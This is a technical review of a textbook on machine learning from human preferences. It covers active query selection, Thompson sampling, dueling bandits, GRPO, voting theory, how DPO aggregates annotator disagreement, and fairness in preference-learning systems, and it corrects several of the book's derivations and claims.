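The evidence from language models is mixed. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), a separate method generally achieved better win rates than other selection strategies in the last few rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) introduced another method, also called ADPO, which asks people only about pairs where the model is unsure and trains on the model's own guesses for the rest. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found "little to no benefit over random sampling" when developers collect comparisons during DPO training. It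 attributes this to modern models' strong priors and the rich pool of replies they produce. Its experiments covered only small models and one selection strategy. They did not test D-optimal design, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes as a particularly popular basis for such methods. Even so, a team should compare any selection method with random choice before budgeting for an 80% saving.

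Two of the methods that Melikidze and colleagues introduce favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which is nearly the opposite of choosing evenly matched pairs. They cite evidence that pairs with a large gap are good for fine-tuning. The two approaches don't necessarily conflict, because Fisher information is used to choose pairs that help estimate utilities precisely, while a developer usually wants a model that writes good replies.

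### Thompson sampling

A learner that always picks the option that looks best may never discover a better one, but if it keeps experimenting, it gives people too many bad options. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for clinical trials in 1933, balances the two by drawing one plausible set of utilities at random and acting as if it were true.

Suppose an app shows someone an item with features V, and the person likes it with probability σ(U·V), where U is their unknown taste. (For pairwise comparisons, V becomes the difference between two items' features.) Each round has four steps:

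1. Find the most probable taste, Û, given a standard normal prior and the responses so far.
2. Compute G = I + the sum of p(1 − p)VVᵀ over past items, with p evaluated at Û. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian with mean Û and covariance G⁻¹.
3. Draw a taste Ũ from this Gaussian.
4. Show the item with the highest Ũ·V and record the response.

In the book's example, taste is a single number with posterior mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5, and three items have features 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3. A draw of 1.6 from the posterior gives them utilities of 0.80, 1.60 and −0.48, so the app shows item 2. A draw of 0.7 leads to the same choice. A draw of −0.1 gives −0.05, −0.10 and 0.03, so the app shows item 3. This happens only when the draw is negative, which has a probability of about 0.8% because zero is 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. The app never shows item 1, because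 item 2 has a higher utility on every positive draw and item 3 does on every negative one.

"Machine Learning from Human Preferences" calls the choice of item 3 "exploration", but a response to item 3 gives only about an eighth as much information about the person's taste as a response to item 2. Thompson sampling tries an item in proportion to its chance of being the best, regardless of how informative a response to it would be.

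The example's posterior is also too narrow if its five observations came from these three items. Five likes for item 2 would give a mean of about 1.18, close to the book's figure, but a standard deviation of 0.73. The app would then show item 3 about 5% of the time.

Because of this sensitivity, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* warns that Thompson sampling needs an accurate posterior. If an approximation halved the standard deviation in the example to 0.25, the chance of showing item 3 would fall from 0.8% to less than one in a million, and the app would almost never collect the data that could show its estimate was wrong. If the approximation were too wide, the app would keep showing poor items.

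"Machine Learning from Human Preferences" lists a point estimate among the poor substitutes for a posterior, but later calls online DPO "essentially Thompson Sampling". Ordinary DPO trains one set of weights, so it has no posterior for Thompson sampling to draw from. The variety in a language model's replies reflects the probabilities it has learned, not uncertainty about what people want. The advice against adding exploration bonuses also needs a qualification, because the chapter later covers Feel-good Thompson sampling, which adds such a bonus.

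The guarantees also assume that preferences stay fixed. Every response adds to G, so if a person's taste changes, the posterior keeps narrowing around what they used to like. "Machine Learning from Human Preferences" suggests giving old responses less weight, using only a recent window, or testing for abrupt changes. Each remedy discards some useful information if the person's taste hasn't changed.

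### Dueling bandits and the meaning of "best"

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner sees only which of two options won, and regret measures how far the options it shows fall short of the best one. Strong regret is based on the worse of the two options shown, and weak regret on the better. In one of the chapter's exercises, option 1 beats option 2 60% of the time and option 3 70% of the time. A learner that shows options 2 and 3 has a strong regret of 0.2 per round and a weak regret of 0.1.

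Weak regret suits cases where a person can take the better option and ignore the other, and strong regret those where the person has to experience both. Strong regret reaches zero only when the learner pairs the best option with itself. That comparison provides no information, so keeping strong regret low requires the learner to eventually stop comparing different options.

One algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps a current champion, drops rivals that are clearly worse, and promotes any rival that is clearly better. Over T rounds it finds the best option with probability at least 1 − 1/T. But the proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which the trip to Paris plus a dollar violated, and there may not be a best option at all. The book covers three kinds of winner:

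- A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. It may not exist.
- A Borda winner has the highest average win rate. There is always at least one.
- A von Neumann winner is a lottery over options, which the learner uses to pick one at random.

If Bradley-Terry holds, the option with the highest utility is the winner under every definition. Otherwise, the definitions can give different winners. An option that beats each rival 51% of the time is the Condorcet winner, but another option that narrowly loses to it and beats all the others by wide margins has a higher Borda score. "Machine Learning from Human Preferences" calls the choice between definitions normative because it determines the algorithm's goal.

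In Stanford's copy, the *Action* chapter defines the von Neumann winner too weakly, requiring only that a lottery over the options beat an option drawn uniformly at random. In the chapter's own table of six options, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time, C beats A 52% of the time, and all three beat D, E and F. A, B and C each pass the chapter's test on their own, because each beats four of the six options. The standard definition requires the lottery to at least tie every option in expectation. Always choosing A fails this requirement because A loses to C. The lottery that meets it picks A with probability 37.5%, B with 25% and C with 37.5%. It ties A, B and C and beats the others.

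Stanford's older slides for *Decisions* come closer, but they require the lottery to beat every fixed option with probability strictly greater than one half. No lottery can do this, because it would then also have to beat itself with probability greater than one half.

### Continuous choices and people who teach

Some choices have no short list of options. An artist tuning a computer-generated fire, for example, can adjust many settings. The artist can judge which of two fires looks better but can't easily score either one. Preferential Bayesian optimization fits a Gaussian process to the answers and uses it to choose the next pair. One rule, qEUBO, chooses the set of options whose best member has the highest expected utility, and it provably converges under the book's conditions. A similar rule, qEI, chooses options by their expected improvement over the current best guess, but in a counterexample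 with four options it repeats the same pair forever.

Optimizing from comparisons is also slow. For POP-BO, one algorithm in the chapter, the bound on total regret after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), compared with T^(1/2) when the learner can measure utility directly. After 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* therefore recommends numerical ratings where people can give reliable ones.

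(The chapter defines the Condorcet winner here as the option with the highest average probability of winning, which is really the Borda winner. The slip is harmless in this setting, because the method assumes a single underlying utility.)

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework for assistance games, models the person as a player in a game with a robot, whereas all the methods above model the person as a passive source of answers. The two players share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person may do better by teaching than by demonstrating. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea might emphatically refuse coffee so that the robot stops offering it.

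This works only if the robot expects to be taught. A learner that takes the refusal at face value would conclude that the person hates coffee. "Machine Learning from Human Preferences" warns that CIRL also assumes people are roughly rational and want to teach, but many are inattentive or don't know that a system is learning from them. The interface can also distort answers, since people favour options that come first or are already selected.

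### From policy gradients to GRPO

An optional part of *Action* returns to the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. Each word or word fragment that a language model writes is an action, and the reward model scores the finished reply. Developers want to raise the average reward, but they can't differentiate through the random choice of words. The solution is the identity ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the gradient of the average reward into an average that they can estimate from samples:

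gradient = average of r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x)

Developers sample replies from the language model and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise, and it introduces no bias as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the reply, because the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. PPO learns its baseline with a second network, the critic, which is typically as large as the language model.

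Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the critic. For each prompt, the developers sample a group of replies, subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. For example, four replies with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It also limits the size of each step and penalizes departure from the reference policy.

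"Machine Learning from Human Preferences" connects GRPO to DPO through groups of two replies, where it says the advantage is proportional to the difference in reward. That is true only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, however large the difference is. A pair that the reward model rates 51 to 49 therefore pushes on the language model as hard as a pair it rates 99 to 1. Larger groups preserve the relative gaps between replies, but if all the replies to a prompt are almost equally good, GRPO still stretches their tiny differences to the same spread as any other group's.

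## Combining preferences and deciding whose count

A reward model gives each reply one score, even when the people who supplied the comparisons disagree about it. Training therefore settles their disagreements by a rule that usually nobody chose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (Conitzer et al., 2024) calls this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". The textbook discusses this problem in *Aggregation* and "Whose?".

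### What no voting rule can do

Majority voting sometimes produces no ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other rules have problems too. His theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all four of the conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*:

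- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any coherent individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.

(IIA for choice models is about what happens when the menu changes. Here the menu stays the same and people's rankings change.)

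Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that picks one winner is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking, provided that at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. As of June 2026, the summary in Stanford's *Aggregation* shortens this to the claim that non-dictatorial rules are "always manipulable". That omits the condition that voters may hold any ranking, which the chapter drops in its first way around the theorem.

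Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Preferences about the length of a chatbot's reply might fit this pattern. When preferences are single-peaked, a group can choose the median favourite. With favourites at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the outcome is 5. The voter at 9 would prefer a higher number but can't raise the outcome by lying, because reporting 5 or more leaves it unchanged and reporting less than 5 lowers it. Hervé Moulin's generalized version adds fixed "phantom" votes, which let a designer shift the outcome without giving anyone a reason to lie. With real favourites at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, two phantoms at 2 move the median from 5 to 3.

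Under mechanism design, the chapter covers payments as another way to encourage honesty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. For annotation, where nobody knows the true answer, peer prediction pays people according to how informative their reports are about other people's reports, though simpler quality checks are often more practical, according to the chapter.

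### The Borda count

The chapter's other way out is to weaken IIA. Under the Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, so an option's score is the number of pairwise wins it collects. Suppose three annotators rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A:

| Option | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score | Average win rate |
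|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 20% |

A wins both of its majority contests, but B has the higher Borda score. If the two dissenters move C to last place and rank B-A-C, A wins by 8 to 7, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B. This violates IIA. The Borda count satisfies a weaker condition, which the textbook calls IIA′, that applies only when the number of options each voter places between A and B also stays the same. Each voter changes the gap between the two scores by one plus that number, so the dissenters change it by less once C is no longer in between.

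Voters can still manipulate the Borda count. In the original example, if two of A's three supporters falsely rank C above B, the scores become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, and A wins.

### What DPO does with disagreement

DPO ranks replies by their Borda scores, under certain conditions. For one prompt, let s(y) be β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to reply y. If developers draw both replies in each pair independently from the same distribution, have plenty of data and train a flexible enough model, then at the minimum of the DPO loss every reply satisfies

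average over rivals y′ of σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = average win rate of y

The left side increases with s(y), and every reply faces the same distribution of rivals, so a reply with a higher average win rate must have a higher s. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) found the link between preference learning and the Borda count, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to DPO.

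With the five annotators above and evenly sampled pairs, the fitted utility of B is about 0.31 higher than A's. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the annotators preferred B. A smaller β makes the trained model favor B more strongly. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model produces B about 21 times as often as A.

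The textbook's version of the theorem is too strong. In it, the policy ratio π/π₀ is proportional to the Borda score, but the condition above guarantees only that the two rank replies in the same order, which is all that Shirali and colleagues claim in their proposition. Suppose there are only two replies, one wins 80% of the time, and β is 0.5. The difference in s is log 4, so the policy ratios are 4^(1/β) to 1, or 16 to 1, while the Borda scores are 4 to 1. The two agree if β is 1, but if β is 0.1, the policy ratios are more than a million to one.

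The printed derivation also has a fraction upside down in the DPO loss, so the two terms combine into one that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A student who codes the loss as printed will train a model that learns nothing from the preference data.

The authors warn that the link can fail in three ways:

- The annotation process may oversample some kinds of reply, such as long or controversial ones.
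- Different groups of annotators may judge different pairs.
- The Bradley-Terry model may be wrong, for example because preferences are intransitive.

In the example, B owes its lead to beating C unanimously. If C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled replies, with A and B sharing the rest equally, DPO favours A instead, however much data is collected. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, after estimating the utilities of different groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer appeared as the alternative in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

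The third warning is mostly mistaken. The condition above uses only the win rates, so the ordering holds even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as with the five annotators, whom no Bradley-Terry model fits. If Bradley-Terry were right, the Borda ranking would be the ranking by utility, and developers would learn nothing new from the theorem.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Win rates carry little information about how strongly people hold their preferences. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer reply 2 to reply 1 (utilities of 1 and 0.5), while the other 10% find reply 2 offensive (utility of −10, against 0.5 for reply 1). Reply 2 wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it, although its average utility is −0.1 and reply 1's is 0.5. Yang and colleagues (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average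 utility to the average utility the method delivers. RLHF and DPO have at least about twice the distortion of Nash learning, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of comparisons against any other policy.

Average utility isn't obviously the right goal, though. In another example, one group wants long summaries, one wants short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium. Medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons and comes first under DPO, even though long and short have higher average utilities. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. But medium gives every group a utility of 1, whereas long and short each give two groups nothing. The preferences are also single-peaked, and the median rule would choose medium too. Shirali and colleagues reject rules that favour the worst-off group because comparisons don't establish a zero point for anyone's utility. Averaging avoids that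 problem but still assumes one person's unit of utility is worth the same as another's, so someone who answers erratically will seem to care less.

Shirali and colleagues prove that it is impossible to learn how to maximize average utility from anonymous comparisons. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that an even split can mean that each person is wavering, that two camps firmly disagree, or that nobody has a preference and the form forces them to guess. The first case calls for averaging out the noise, the second for personalizing the model, and the third for asking a better question.

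Asking people the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. When answers split evenly, two different people disagree half the time. If people contradict themselves only 10% of the time, most of that disagreement is between firm camps. Letting people abstain reveals ties. The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their views, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will look firmer than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

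*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses work by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues, who show that if each user answers only a limited number of questions, pairwise comparisons can't identify the different tastes in a population even with unlimited users, but rankings of three or more replies can. The earlier example of mixed tastes shows why, because the two groups together looked indifferent on every pair, and only their choices among all three options revealed the difference.

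The mixture models that Stanford's *Conclusion* recommends therefore need richer data than anonymous pairs. Shirali and colleagues approximately correct DPO by linking pairs of answers from the same person. They also give an exact method, which needs an answer from every type of user on each pair and learns only from pairs where all types agree. In a test with simulated users who cared about length, the exact method raised DPO's agreement with average utility from 67.4% to 71.7%. They prove that with more than three types, no DPO-style loss can learn the right policy without discarding the disagreements.

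### Preferences about other people

Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, from 1970, shows that when combining people's rankings, it also matters what their preferences are about. The book calls preferences about what happens to other people "nosy". One example is not wanting strangers to see bomb-making instructions.

In the textbook's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. If each person decides about their own reading, "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads", and "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto condition "Prude reads" must beat "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle. If the two cared only about their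 own reading, Lewd would read the book and the conflict would disappear.

When labellers judge a chatbot's replies to other people's questions, their preferences are nosy almost by definition, because they are about what someone else reads. We can't settle how much say labellers should have over that by choosing a better voting rule.

Community Notes, the system on X that attaches reader-written notes to posts, looks for agreement across political camps. The book models the rating that person i gives note j as

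overall average + αᵢ + βⱼ + pᵢ·qⱼ + noise

where αᵢ is the rater's general generosity, βⱼ is the note's quality, and pᵢ·qⱼ is the match between the rater's ideology and the note's slant. (The book's own formula gives α the note's subscript, which would make generosity impossible to separate from quality.) The system shows notes whose βⱼ passes a threshold. Suppose 80% of raters have an ideology of +1 and 20% of −1. A partisan note with quality 0 and slant 1 has an average rating of 0.6, ahead of a neutral note with quality 0.5. The model puts the neutral note first.

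However, the ratings alone don't determine what counts as neutral. Adding the same constant to every pᵢ, and subtracting that constant times qⱼ from each βⱼ, leaves every predicted rating unchanged but can reorder the notes. Something else, such as a penalty on large parameters, has to set the neutral point. Stanford's "Whose?" chapter also points out that the model can't bridge to viewpoints missing among the raters, who are volunteers.

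### From behaviour to unfairness

"Whose?" begins with the inversion problem, in which a learner that ignores context will mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in preferences. *Aggregation* gives the example of doctors whose prescribing changes as they tire during the day.

Random errors from fatigue do limited harm. If a tired annotator guesses 30% of the time, a reply that should win 90% of comparisons wins 78%. This shrinks the estimated utility gap from 2.2 to 1.3 but doesn't change which reply ranks higher. Differences in context between groups are harder to correct. The chapter illustrates them with an imaginary AI assistant that learns from past reviews and helps people write new ones for a conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers.

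| Stage | Convenient choice | Who may lose | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Learn most from people who write long, prompt reviews | Junior reviewers, carers and non-native speakers | A minimum number of questions for each group | More questions for the same overall accuracy |
| Learning | Assume that preferences don't depend on context | Overloaded reviewers | Model the context, or minimize the worst-served group's error | More data, or lower average accuracy |
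| Aggregation | Give more weight to people who write more | Groups that take part less | Equal weight for each person | Noisier estimates |
| Decision | Help all reviewers follow their own habits | Authors who receive harsh or biased reviews | Steer reviewers towards a shared standard | Less autonomy and variety |

To account for context, the chapter subtracts a penalty for the reviewer's workload from the utility of every paper. Because the penalty is the same for each paper, it cancels out of any comparison between two of them. It can explain why a busy reviewer declines papers, but not why their preference between two papers changes. To explain that, the effect of workload has to differ between papers, perhaps by being larger for long ones.

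*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* also blames active learning, because a learner may be most uncertain about well-represented groups with complex preferences. But the opposite seems at least as likely. If a model has separate parameters for each group, it will often be most uncertain about the groups with the least data, and selecting questions by Fisher information will direct more questions to those groups.

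Unfairness can also build up over time. Reviewers who get poor help use the assistant less, so it learns less from them and serves them even worse. The chapter gives an illustrative example, not based on measurements, in which a 10% sampling bias grows into a 40% performance gap. One passage says this happens after a single feedback cycle, while another has a 10% advantage reaching 40% after 15 rounds. In the chapter's formula, the ratio between the groups' quality is raised to the power 1.2 each round, so an initial ratio of 1.1 reaches 1.4 after about seven rounds and 4.3 after fifteen. If returns to data were diminishing, the power would be below 1 and the gap would close. The formula shows that a spiral is possible, but a team would have to measure its own system to know whether to expect one.

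*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommends combining remedies from several stages to break such a spiral. It also suggests periodically resetting the assistant to equal quality for everyone, though this discards useful learning and leaves the original causes in place. Another option is to cap the help that the better-served group gets until the others catch up, but this is harder to defend because it makes the assistant worse for some people without directly making it better for anyone.

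Individual fairness (similar papers get similar treatment) and group fairness (each group of papers gets equally expert reviewers on average) are compatible as the chapter defines them, although "Machine Learning from Human Preferences" also says that no decision rule can satisfy both. A conference could meet both by giving every paper an equally mediocre reviewer. They conflict when the conference also wants to use its experts well and some subfields have few of them.

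### When to override what people say they want

An AI assistant could help a harsh reviewer be consistently harsh, which *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls liberal assistance, or steer them towards constructive criticism, which it calls illiberal assistance. The book favours respecting stated preferences by default. It allows exceptions when following them would harm third parties, when they were formed while the user was tired or manipulated, when a habit does collective damage (harsh reviewing can drive authors out of a field, for example), or when the user has asked for coaching.

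One argument against overriding reviewers is that a "community standard" may just be the dominant group's taste, so enforcing it could erase legitimate differences in reviewing style. The inversion problem is another reason for caution, because a system that can't reliably infer what people want from their behaviour can't reliably tell whether overriding them will give them what they want. This second objection applies more strongly to protecting users from themselves than to protecting others from them, because evidence of harm to an author doesn't depend on inferring what the reviewer wants.

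*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommends that the system explain each override, interfere as little as possible and let people appeal. In the case of the harsh reviewer, it recommends that the assistant soften unjustified harshness but leave the reviewer's judgement of the paper alone.
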